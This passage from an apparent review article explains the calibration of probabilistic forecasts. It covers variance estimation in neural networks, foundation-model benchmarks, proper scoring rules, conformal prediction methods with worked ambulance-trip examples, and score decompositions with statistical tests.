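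Jordahn and colleagues train the network to predict only the mean, freeze it, and then fit the variance on held-out data. The variance is a simple function of the values in one of the network's layers. They repeat the variance fit for each layer and average the resulting distributions, which all have the same mean.

The table gives log scores on test data (lower is better). To make the comparison fair, the researchers multiplied the variances of the competing methods by one constant chosen on the same held-out data.

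| Prediction task | Constant variance | Ordinary likelihood | β-NLL | Faithful | Variance fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy of molecules | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Polarisability of molecules | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Age from photographs | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| House prices in California | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
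| Release year of songs | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

The new method did best on most of the molecular tasks and on the photographs, while β-NLL did better on house prices. Fitting the variance afterwards cannot correct a poor mean. On the polarisability task, the mean-only network had an average error of 0.077, compared with 0.043 for β-NLL.

Held-out data may matter more than the choice of method. Without rescaling, the jointly trained networks had extremely poor log scores because their variances had shrunk almost to zero. But they often still ranked the cases correctly from most to least certain, so rescaling by a single constant fitted on held-out data recovered most of the information. Jordahn and colleagues also saw little sign that the mean was being corrected too weakly. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the log score on validation data was best, before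 the networks had finished learning the mean. The gradients of the loss make weak correction possible, but longer training seems to overcome it in many cases.

A network trained only to predict the mean may discard information about the spread. If one input determines the mean and another the noise, the last layers may keep only information about the input that determines the mean. The method therefore also uses earlier layers, which usually worked better on their own. The risk is smaller when uncertainty depends only on the forecast level, because the variance is then a function of the mean, which the network must keep.

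The approach also works for models too large to retrain. For two models trained on 100 million molecules, replacing a constant variance with this approach lowered the log score (lower is better) from 0.29 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 for AllScAIP. A version that used all layers in a single variance function had a lower average calibration error on both models, but its log score on UMA was 2.07, far worse than with a constant variance. A few cases with much too small a variance could explain this, because they hardly affect average calibration but add very large penalties to the log score.

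### How well calibrated recent general-purpose models are

Time-series foundation models learn from many kinds of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) on online reviews, M5 sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. Its main measure takes the gap between each forecast decile's nominal level (10%, 20% and so on) and the share of outcomes that fell below that decile, then averages the nine gaps.

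The gaps were about 5 percentage points or less on five of the datasets. Every method was overconfident on patents. The two older methods, ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, had larger gaps and were generally underconfident. Two of the foundation models had M5 data in their training sets, so their results on that dataset are less informative.

Adler and colleagues also gave each model different types of output. Quantiles, a Student's t and a mixture of distributions did about equally well, but normal distributions were consistently underconfident. They suggest that the normal is not flexible enough. The temperature example suggests a more specific explanation. A normal curve fitted by likelihood to heavy-tailed errors becomes too wide in the middle, and the study measured confidence only with central intervals of 20% to 80%.

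Long forecasts were overconfident when models made them in stretches, treating their predictions for one stretch as data for the next. Feeding back only the median discards the uncertainty accumulated so far. Feeding back several quantiles or randomly drawn values preserves some of it, but these forecasts were still overconfident, especially when each stretch was short. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast the whole period at once, tended to be better calibrated.

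*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares models on 101 tabular datasets. Tabular foundation models take the training rows as input and predict new rows without changing their weights. Two of them, ExaOneTabular and TabPFN v3, had the best average CRPS ranks in September 2026, at 8.72 and 8.73 among 51 models. The leading group was significantly better than standard tree-based baselines. The benchmark uses at most 2,400 training rows per dataset, which may favour foundation models because other models gain more from additional data. The order of the models changed with the score, and a conformal correction of one leading model did not improve its interval score.

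None of these three studies shows whether the models are calibrated at each forecast level. Adler and colleagues pool the cases within each dataset and also look at how calibration changes with the forecast horizon. Landsgesell and colleagues report coverage and a PIT test for each dataset as a whole. They also measure how much the stated standard deviation varies between cases, which would expose a constant-noise forecast, but not whether it is larger where errors tend to be larger. Jordahn and colleagues come closest, but they test how well stated uncertainty ranks the cases by error, not calibration at each level. For their two largest models, removing the cases with the highest stated uncertainty lowered the average error almost as much as removing the cases with the largest actual errors.

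The constant-noise forecaster from the simulated example would have an average gap of 4.3 percentage points on the measure used by Adler and colleagues. That is about as good as the foundation models, even though its 90% intervals cover only 72% of the 40-minute trips. Checking calibration by forecast level would only require splitting the existing test cases by predicted median, with no new forecasts.

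A common check on weather models that are trained on past data and generate their own ensembles is to compare the average spread of the runs with their average error. The constant-noise trip forecasts would also pass this check.

Training such models on the CRPS can also make them understate their spread. The score subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. With M runs, averaging over all M² pairs includes each run paired with itself at a distance of zero, which shrinks the average by a factor of (M − 1)/M. The score then subtracts too little for spread. For normal errors, the standard deviation with the best expected score is 38% of the true one with two runs, 83% with ten and 96% with fifty. Averaging only over pairs of different runs removes the bias.

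### Do proper scores reward overconfidence?

In *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026) argue that proper scores frequently favour sharpness at the expense of calibration. They trained two kinds of model, each on several losses, to forecast hourly European electricity prices a day ahead. One loss, which Youngseog Chung and colleagues proposed in 2021, directly rewards quantiles with the right coverage and adds a term for sharpness.

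| Model | Trained on | CRPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | Pinball loss (proper) | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| Quantile regression | Chung's calibration loss | 21.74 | 0.273 |
| Normalizing flow (a flexible density model) | Log score (proper) | 31.51 | 0.219 |
| Normalizing flow | CRPS (proper) | 24.87 | 0.145 |
| Normalizing flow | Energy score (proper) | 25.08 | 0.156 |

These results do not support the claim, because the loss designed for calibration produced the worst calibration and the pinball loss produced the best. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the pinball version used a separate linear regression for each hour and quantile, while the other used a small neural network with an untuned balance between calibration and sharpness. The study does show that training on a proper score does not guarantee calibration, since the PIT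 histograms of both kinds of model showed clear bias or overconfidence.

A proper score cannot reward overconfidence in expectation, because the true distribution has the lowest expected score. Pohle's decomposition shows that even an imperfect forecaster would lower their expected score by removing miscalibration.

A score can rank an overconfident forecaster above a calibrated one who knows less, as with Pohle's noisily informed and constant forecasters. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 4, but the forecaster states 2. Another has errors of 5 and states 5. The first forecaster's 90% intervals cover only 59% of outcomes, yet its expected CRPS is better, at 2.44 against 2.82. It scores better because its errors are smaller, and it would improve its CRPS to 2.26 by stating their true standard deviation. Adler and colleagues found that a score closely related to the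 CRPS ranked ARIMA first on the glucose data, although it was not the best calibrated. Such rankings are a good reason to report calibration separately, but they don't show a bias towards sharpness that would encourage forecasters to understate uncertainty.

Overconfidence arises because training minimises the average score on a limited sample, within a limited set of models.

Overfitting makes in-sample residuals too small, as the simulated example showed, so intervals based on them miss too often. If a linear regression with 10 coefficients is fitted to 40 cases, the standard deviation of the residuals is about 87% of the true error standard deviation, while that of the errors for new outcomes at the same inputs is about 112%. Normal 90% intervals based on the residuals then cover roughly 80% of new outcomes. With 20 coefficients, they cover about 66%. The training score improves in both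 cases under any proper score.

If electricity prices spike on 1% of days, independently of one another, a 100-day training period contains no spikes 37% of the time. A flexible model trained on such a period has no examples from which to learn a long upper tail. Real spikes come in clusters, so samples without spikes are even more common. Lettner and colleagues suggest that dependence over time and changing seasons may have undermined the calibration loss.

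When a model cannot represent the true distribution, the score used to fit it determines which approximation it learns, even with unlimited data. For the simulated trips, the best constant standard deviation is 5.29 minutes under the log score but 4.35 under the CRPS, which gives less weight to the large errors on long trips. The 90% intervals from the CRPS fit cover 85% of all trips but only 63% of the 40-minute trips. If the standard deviation can vary in proportion to the forecast level, both scores lead to the correct value of 0.2 times the level, and the overconfidence disappears.

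## Conformal prediction: intervals with guaranteed average coverage

Conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals using errors on held-out data, which avoids the overconfidence that comes from using in-sample residuals. If new cases resemble the held-out ones, the intervals have at least the stated coverage on average, however poor the forecasting model. This guarantee does not apply to each forecast level separately. The simplest version of the method, like a constant-noise forecast, gives intervals of the same width at every level, so they are too wide where uncertainty is low and too narrow where it is high.

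### The split conformal algorithm

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction and published a book on it in 2005. The original method refits the model for every candidate value of every new outcome. The split version fits it only once, and Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, recommend it for its low computing cost. It has five steps:

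1. Divide the past cases at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the forecasting model to the training set only.
3. Forecast the n calibration cases and sort their absolute residuals from smallest to largest.
4. For intervals with stated probability 1 − α, compute k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest absolute residual.
5. For every new case, state the interval from the forecast minus q to the forecast plus q.

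Suppose the calibration set contains nine ambulance trips.

| Forecast level | Absolute residuals of the three calibration trips |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.5, 1.4, 2.6 |
| 20 minutes | 1.2, 3.2, 5.6 |
| 40 minutes | 2.8, 7.2, 12.0 |

For 80% intervals, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The eighth smallest residual is 7.2 minutes, so the interval is 2.8 to 17.2 minutes for a 10-minute forecast and 32.8 to 47.2 minutes for a 40-minute forecast. For 95% intervals, k is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine residuals, so the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration cases.

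### Why the average coverage is guaranteed

Cases are exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. The guarantee then follows from a simple argument about ranks:

1. The calibration trips and the new trip are exchangeable, and the model was blind to all of them. The new trip's absolute residual is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among the n + 1 residuals (ignoring ties).
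2. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new residual is no larger than q, which means that its rank is k or lower.
3. The probability of this is k/(n + 1). Because k is rounded up, this is at least 1 − α, and it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1).

With nine trips and k = 8, the coverage is exactly 80%. This result does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model. A bad model has large residuals, so its intervals are wide.

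The 80% coverage is an average over both possible calibration sets and new trips. Coverage varies between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for sets of nine trips and 1.3 points for sets of 1,000. If the errors have standard deviations of 2, 4 and 8 minutes at the three levels, as in the simulated example, the margin of 7.2 minutes covers 85% of new trips.

### What the guarantee permits at each level

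The first step of the proof holds for a trip drawn at random from all trips, but it fails once the dispatcher knows the forecast level. In the simulated example, a 40-minute trip has a larger absolute residual than a randomly chosen trip 68% of the time, while a 10-minute trip does so only 32% of the time. The margin of 7.2 minutes therefore covers almost all 10-minute trips, 93% of 20-minute trips and 63% of 40-minute trips.

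More calibration data would not solve this. As the calibration set grows, the intervals approach the ones built from pooled residuals in the simulated example, and so do their coverage errors at each forecast level.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor gives each patient an interval for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure, and the intervals have 95% average coverage. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25. If those patients are 4% of the total, 99% coverage among the rest still gives an average of 95%.

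### Dividing residuals by an estimated spread

One remedy is to estimate the spread of the errors for each case, for instance with a second model trained on absolute residuals. The forecaster divides each calibration residual by its estimated spread, finds the quantile q of these scaled residuals and states

forecast ± q × estimated spread.

If the estimated spread is 0.2 times the forecast level, the scaled residuals of the nine trips are 0.25, 0.70 and 1.30 at 10 minutes, 0.30, 0.80 and 1.40 at 20 minutes, and 0.35, 0.90 and 1.50 at 40 minutes. The eighth smallest is 1.40, so the 80% margins are 2.8, 5.6 and 11.2 minutes, compared with the correct margins of 2.6, 5.1 and 10.3.

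Average coverage is still guaranteed if the spread model is fitted on the training data, because the scaled residuals are exchangeable too. Coverage at each forecast level depends on how good the spread model is.

Scaling intervals by the average error can leave coverage uneven even when that average is estimated perfectly. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) gives a case where the mean absolute error is constant but the quantiles of the errors are not. Suppose that on one route every trip is 4 minutes early or late, while on another 80% of trips are exactly on time and 20% are off by 20 minutes. Both routes have a mean absolute error of 4 minutes, so scaling does not change the intervals. If the routes are equally common, a margin of 4 minutes covers 90% of all trips but only 80% of trips on the second route.

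### Conformalized quantile regression

Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès proposed another remedy in 2019. The forecaster trains one model for the lower end of the interval, l, and another for the upper end, u, using the pinball loss. Each calibration case then gets the score

E = max(l − y, y − u).

The score is positive if the outcome y lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. For an interval from 33 to 45 minutes, a trip of 46 minutes scores 1 and a trip of 36 minutes scores −3. The forecaster takes the same quantile of these scores as before and moves both ends of the interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if the quantile is negative.

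The interval can be lopsided, and its width can vary with any pattern the quantile models have learned, but the correction is the same for every case. If the original 90% intervals cover 95% of short trips and 85% of an equal number of long ones, average coverage is already 90%, so the correction is nearly zero and the intervals remain too wide for short trips and too narrow for long ones.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage everywhere

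Suppose a dispatcher wants guaranteed 90% coverage for trips of exactly 23.417 km. No earlier trip had that length, so we cannot rule out from the data that such trips behave unlike all others. An interval with this guarantee would therefore have to be wide enough to include almost any outcome.

Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman turned this idea into a theorem, which Barber and colleagues restate. If a method guarantees coverage at almost every predictor value for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length. The exceptions are predictor values with a positive probability of recurring, such as a particular day of the week. The theorem does not apply to forecasters who assume that similar trips have similar errors. They can approach correct coverage everywhere as the data grow, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

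A weaker goal is coverage of at least 1 − α in every possible group that contains at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way to achieve this is to raise average coverage to 1 − αδ. Then even if all the misses fall in one group of share δ, that group's miss rate is at most α. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, the doctor would have to state 99.5% intervals for everyone. With normal errors, these are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without assumptions about the distribution.

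### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

The problem becomes manageable when the forecaster chooses the groups beforehand. Mondrian conformal prediction splits the calibration cases into groups and computes a separate quantile for each, so the rank argument applies within every group. The software package described in *pintervals* (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026) includes this method. Bins of the forecast level are valid groups because the forecaster knows the level before the outcome. For the trips, three bins would give correct average coverage at 10, 20 and 40 minutes without a model of the spread.

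Each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite 90% interval and many more for a stable one. When some groups are too small, the package can pool groups whose errors have similar distributions, but the guarantee then holds only for the pool as a whole. Within a wide bin, coverage can still be too high at one end and too low at the other.

The package can also guarantee coverage within bins of the outcome, such as low, medium and high values. For example, the intervals could be guaranteed to contain 90% of the trips that turn out to take more than 50 minutes. In the simulated example, the 90% intervals of the true distribution contained only 53% of such trips, because of the forecaster's dilemma. A method that guarantees 90% for them must therefore produce wider intervals than the true distribution does for at least some forecasts. That may suit someone who mainly fears missing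 a rare disaster, but a dispatcher who has a forecast of 40 minutes and wants to know the chance of a longer trip needs bins of the forecast.

### Power flows between Norway and Denmark

Statnett, Norway's grid operator, checks the network for overloads before the balancing power market clears, so it has to predict how much balancing power will flow through its undersea cables to Denmark. Statnett compared ten ways of putting 80% intervals around these forecasts, using about 5,600 test cases from 58 days. The table shows six of them, along with the range of flows that the available cable capacity allows.

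| Method | Coverage | Average width (MW) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 80% | 175 | 300 |
| Past residuals from cases with similar forecasts | 78% | 153 | 301 |
| Residuals from the last 20 time steps | 56% | 148 | 413 |
| Conformal with scaled residuals | 78% | 155 | 269 |
| Quantile regression with decision trees | 80% | 151 | 218 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 81% | 155 | 218 |
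| Whole range of available capacity | 100% | 304 | 304 |

Split conformal prediction achieved exactly the stated coverage, but it scored barely better than the capacity range, which requires no forecast. Its intervals often included flows that were impossible given the capacity.

Grouping residuals by forecast level narrowed the intervals but did not improve the score. The uncertainty depends mainly on factors other than the forecast level, especially the available capacity. When little capacity is available, the forecast cannot be far off. Two equal forecasts can have very different available capacities, so checking residuals against the forecast level alone would have missed most of this pattern.

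Scaling the residuals helped because the spread model could take the available capacity into account. Quantile regression helped more, probably because it also allows asymmetric intervals, which suit cases such as a cable forecast to run at full capacity, where the flow can only turn out lower. The conformal correction made almost no difference because the quantile models' intervals already covered 80.2% of outcomes. Clipping those intervals to the available capacity lowered the score further, from 218 to 214.

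### Process rates in clouds

Process rates inside clouds, such as the rate at which droplets merge into rain, span many orders of magnitude. In *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates*, Simm, Hoose and Beucler (2026) trained machine-learning models to reproduce six such rates from the output of a weather model. They put 90% intervals around the results using split conformal prediction and conformalized quantile regression, with three models for each.

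Average coverage was close to the target for both methods, at 88 to 92% for split conformal and 86 to 91% for the quantile version. The split conformal intervals were narrower on average for all six processes. For the freezing of rain, one set of quantile intervals was almost 2,000 times as wide as the narrowest split conformal intervals.

This apparent advantage comes from the skewed data. Most rates are tiny, so a tiny margin covers 90% of cases, and the misses are concentrated among the large rates that matter most for rainfall. For the merging of droplets into rain, split conformal intervals covered almost 100% of the rates smaller than the margin and far fewer than 90% of those above it. The quantile intervals covered about 90% throughout.

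Simm and colleagues grouped these cases by the true rate, which can make even correct intervals appear to have poor coverage at high rates. The difference between the methods is too large to dismiss for that reason, but grouping by predicted rate would show more directly what coverage a user can expect.

Conformal correction sometimes moved coverage away from the target. For one quantile model of droplet merging, it lowered coverage from 89.5% to 86.4%. Chance could not explain this drop if the 1.6 million calibration cases were independent, but cases from the same day share the same weather. The calibration cases came from six days in 2022 and the test cases from seven days in 2023. These two sets of days may have differed, in which case the exchangeability assumption failed.

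### Forecasts over time

Time series are rarely exchangeable, because errors cluster and conditions change. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 to correct the coverage as outcomes arrive. After each outcome, the forecaster updates the miss rate used to set the next interval:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. The changes balance when one outcome in ten is a miss.

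This keeps the long-run miss rate near its target, but misses can still concentrate under certain conditions. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) tested it against their own local method, which gives more weight to past errors from cases with similar predictors. They divided the test cases into four regions by predictor values known in advance. The table shows results for one-step-ahead 90% intervals, using the version of their method based on absolute residuals.

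| Data | Method | Overall coverage | Lowest and highest coverage by region | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with unequal noise | Split conformal | 89.8% | 70.6%, 99.5% | 4.58 |
| | Adaptive | 90.0% | 71.4%, 99.5% | 4.65 |
| | Local | 90.1% | 89.6%, 90.4% | 4.20 |
| Output of a Texas wind farm (MWh) | Split conformal | 92.3% | 79.1%, 95.0% | 73.7 |
| | Adaptive | 90.5% | 76.0%, 93.4% | 67.7 |
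| | Local | 90.7% | 89.1%, 91.3% | 65.0 |
| Bike hire in Washington, D.C. | Split conformal | 90.3% | 80.7%, 100% | 1.43 |
| | Adaptive | 89.9% | 80.1%, 100% | 1.42 |
| | Local | 89.8% | 88.4%, 91.0% | 1.26 |

The adaptive method came closer to 90% overall on all three datasets, but its coverage varied between regions about as much as before. The local method largely evened out coverage across regions, with narrower intervals, but it needs enough similar cases. In a harder simulation with changing volatility, it covered only 85% and 87% in the two outer regions, where data were sparse, still more than split conformal's 73% and 55%.

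If intervals for each of the next ten hours had 90% coverage and their misses were independent, all ten would be right only 35% of the time. Using 99% intervals for each hour raises this to at least 90%, because the chance of any miss is at most the sum of the ten 1% miss rates. However, these intervals are wider than necessary when misses tend to occur together. On the wind data, a method of this kind contained the whole ten-hour path 97.8% of the time, although the target was 90%.

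He and Yang instead divide the squared error at each hour by the recent average for that horizon, so that later hours do not dominate, and combine the ten results into one score. The prediction region contains all paths whose score is below the local 90% quantile. It covered 90.4% of the wind paths overall and between 84% and 92% by region, and was smaller. Their theory replaces exchangeability with other assumptions, including that the series behaves the same way throughout. Its coverage guarantees are approximate.

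On series that do change, few methods do better than simple scaling. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) compared methods on nine public series. The two that came closest to the target coverage were the adaptive update applied to errors divided by the average size of the last 20, and conformal PID control, which also adjusts for the accumulated number of misses. The paper's own method, which gives more weight to past errors from periods with similar oscillations, was no better than the plain adaptive method on the real series.

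### Estimating the parts of the interval score

The simulated example split the average interval score into uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration, using the known correct interval at each level. With real data, analysts have to estimate that interval.

A forecaster gives 50% intervals for the durations of eight trips. The interval is 6 to 14 minutes for each of four short trips, which take 8, 9, 11 and 12 minutes, and 36 to 44 minutes for each of four long trips, which take 28, 35, 45 and 52 minutes. The recalibrated intervals in the table run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the outcomes that followed each forecast. For 50% intervals, the interval score multiplies the distance between an interval and an outcome outside it by 4.

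| Intervals | Short trips | Long trips | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 6 to 14 | 36 to 44 | 50% | 8 | 17 |
| Recalibrated | 8.5 to 11.5 | 31.5 to 48.5 | 50% | 10 | 14 |
| The same for all trips | 10 to 40 | 10 to 40 | 50% | 30 | 40 |

Uncertainty is 40, the score of the best single interval. Discrimination is 40 − 14 = 26, the gain from distinguishing short trips from long ones, where 14 is the score of the recalibrated intervals. Miscalibration is 17 − 14 = 3, and the three terms add up to the stated intervals' score, 40 − 26 + 3 = 17. All three sets of intervals cover exactly half the trips, and the stated ones are the narrowest, but the recalibrated ones score better.

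When nearly every case has its own interval, isotonic distributional regression (Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2021) forms the groups by assuming that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. Suppose six trips are listed in increasing order of forecast, and we record whether each took more than 12 minutes: no, yes, no, no, yes, yes. The estimated probability of exceeding 12 minutes must not fall from one trip to the next, but the second trip took longer than that and the next two did not. The method therefore averages these three outcomes, which gives probabilities of 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1 and 1. Repeating this for every threshold produces a full distribution for each trip, and its quantiles form the recalibrated interval.

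This method never gives negative estimates of discrimination or miscalibration. But the regression also fits chance patterns in the evaluation data, so even an ideal forecaster shows some miscalibration in a finite sample.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Allen and colleagues applied the decomposition to eight methods' 90% intervals for the test scores of schoolchildren in Tennessee (433 test cases), bike hire in Washington, D.C. (2,178) and the number of comments on Facebook posts (8,190). Six of the methods combine a linear model (ridge regression), a random forest or a neural network with either split conformal prediction or scaled residuals. The other two use a neural network that predicts quantiles, with and without conformal correction. Coverage was between 87% and 91% in every case.

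| Method | School tests: width, score | Bike hire: width, score | Facebook: width, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, split conformal | 0.17, 0.22 | 2.21, 3.30 | 3.72, 12.59 |
| Linear, scaled residuals | 0.19, 0.23 | 2.18, 2.99 | 3.46, 8.41 |
| Random forest, split conformal | 0.18, 0.22 | 0.71, 1.19 | 1.87, 9.26 |
| Random forest, scaled residuals | 0.18, 0.22 | 0.68, 1.16 | 1.62, 7.56 |
| Neural network, split conformal | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.73, 1.30 | 2.34, 11.52 |
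| Neural network, scaled residuals | 0.22, 0.28 | 0.65, 1.15 | 1.78, 8.39 |
| Quantile network, conformalized | 0.19, 0.26 | 0.59, 0.93 | 1.11, 6.17 |
| Quantile network | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.59, 0.79 | 1.57, 4.34 |

Scaling the residuals improved the scores of all three models on the two larger datasets, by 18 to 33% on Facebook and 3 to 12% on bike hire. On these datasets, all the methods except the less informative linear models had similar discrimination, so they differed mainly in miscalibration. The quantile networks were the least miscalibrated, but no method was perfectly calibrated.

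On the school data, miscalibration exceeded discrimination for most methods, so giving every pupil the same interval would have scored better. The training set was probably too small for the complex models, and the test set had 433 cases, fewer than the 500 recommended for the decomposition.

### Why shorter intervals can be worse

On the Facebook data, the conformalized quantile network does best on the usual criteria, with exactly 90% coverage and the shortest intervals, but its score is 42% worse than that of the uncorrected network, whose intervals are wider and cover 89%. The difference between score and width is the penalty for misses, which averages 5.06 for the corrected network and 2.77 for the uncorrected one. The two miss about equally often, so the corrected network's misses are much larger, possibly because it had less training data after the conformal step used some for calibration.

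Allen and colleagues give the random forest with scaled residuals as another example. Its intervals for the Facebook data are fairly short and cover 90%, but the decomposition shows both high miscalibration and high discrimination. Intervals that are calibrated only on average can be short for the wrong reason, as with the width-minimising formula in the first section.

They add that among auto-calibrated intervals, a shorter interval is more informative and scores better, which is usually but not always true. Suppose every trip has a forecast of 30 minutes, and the error standard deviation is equally often 2, 4 or 8 minutes. A forecaster who cannot tell these trips apart gives them all a 50% interval of ±2.5 minutes, which is auto-calibrated and 5.0 minutes wide. A forecaster who can tell them apart gives correct intervals that average 6.3 minutes wide. These wider intervals have a better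 (lower) expected score, 11.9 compared with 12.6. When the spread varies, average width is therefore an unreliable guide to quality, even for calibrated intervals.

### What the ordering assumption can miss

Two intervals are comparable in isotonic regression only if one is at least as high as the other at both ends. The intervals 7 to 13 and 27 to 53 are comparable, but 15 to 25 and 10 to 30 are not, because one lies inside the other. Fixed-width intervals are always comparable. For the two quantile networks on the Facebook data, only about 60% of pairs were comparable, which left less information for estimating the recalibrated intervals.

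The assumption can also hide real information. The sign-biased forecaster from the wind section gets a discrimination of zero, although a user could benefit from reversing its forecasts.

The more relevant case here is uncertainty that falls as the forecast rises, as with economic growth. Suppose the correct 90% interval is −8 to 8 at a forecast of 0, and −1 to 5 at a forecast of 2. The correct upper end falls from 8 to 5, but isotonic regression does not allow the upper end to fall as the forecast rises, so it gives both groups the same upper end, somewhere between 5 and 8. The recalibrated intervals are therefore still partly wrong, and the decomposition understates the miscalibration of a forecast that assumes constant noise.

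The decomposition also evaluates intervals using only the information they contain. If a forecaster ignores cable capacity, cases with equal forecasts get the same fixed-width interval, and the analyst has to group the cases by capacity to see that the errors depend on it.

### The CRPS and statistical tests

A 2024 paper by Sebastian Arnold, Eva-Maria Walz, Johanna Ziegel and Tilmann Gneiting decomposes the CRPS in the same way. Let F be the stated distributions, R the recalibrated ones from isotonic regression, and C the overall distribution of outcomes. With averages over all cases,

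- uncertainty = average CRPS of C
- discrimination = average CRPS of C − average CRPS of R
- miscalibration = average CRPS of F − average CRPS of R.

For the constant-noise forecast in the simulated example, using the true distributions for R, this gives 7.56 − 4.93 + 0.20 = 2.83 minutes.

The ordering requirement is stricter for full distributions. One distribution is higher than another only if it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding every threshold. Two normal distributions with different spreads never meet this condition, because their cumulative distribution functions always cross. Those for the 10-minute and 40-minute trips cross at zero minutes, too far into the tails to matter, but those of distributions with similar means and different spreads cross near the middle.

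To judge whether one forecaster is better calibrated than another, analysts also need to know how uncertain these terms are. This is hard with isotonic regression, which can overfit and whose behaviour in large samples is unclear, especially for time series. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) therefore recalibrate with a linear regression of outcomes on forecasts. Their tests compare the miscalibration or discrimination of two forecasters, for means or single quantiles but not for full distributions.

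They illustrate the decomposition with daily forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns on a US stock index future from 2008 to 2022. Banks use such forecasts to measure risk. A small p-value is evidence of miscalibration.

| Forecast | p-value of calibration test | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using price changes within the day | 0.003 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 4.018 |
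| GARCH | 0.006 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 4.089 |
| Quantile of the last 250 days | 0.321 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.114 |

The only forecast that passes the calibration test has by far the worst score. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on calibration tests can favour such forecasts, which react slowly to a crisis. In another application to US inflation, professional forecasters and consumers were about equally well calibrated and their scores usually did not differ significantly, but the professionals had significantly better discrimination.

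Linear recalibration can detect the fault in the constant-noise trip forecasts. Their stated 95% quantile is the forecast level plus 8.7 minutes, while the true one is 1.33 times the level. The true quantile is therefore a linear function of the stated one, with a slope of 1.33 instead of 1. If the spread rises and then falls as the level increases, as it does for wind power, a straight line captures only part of the miscalibration.
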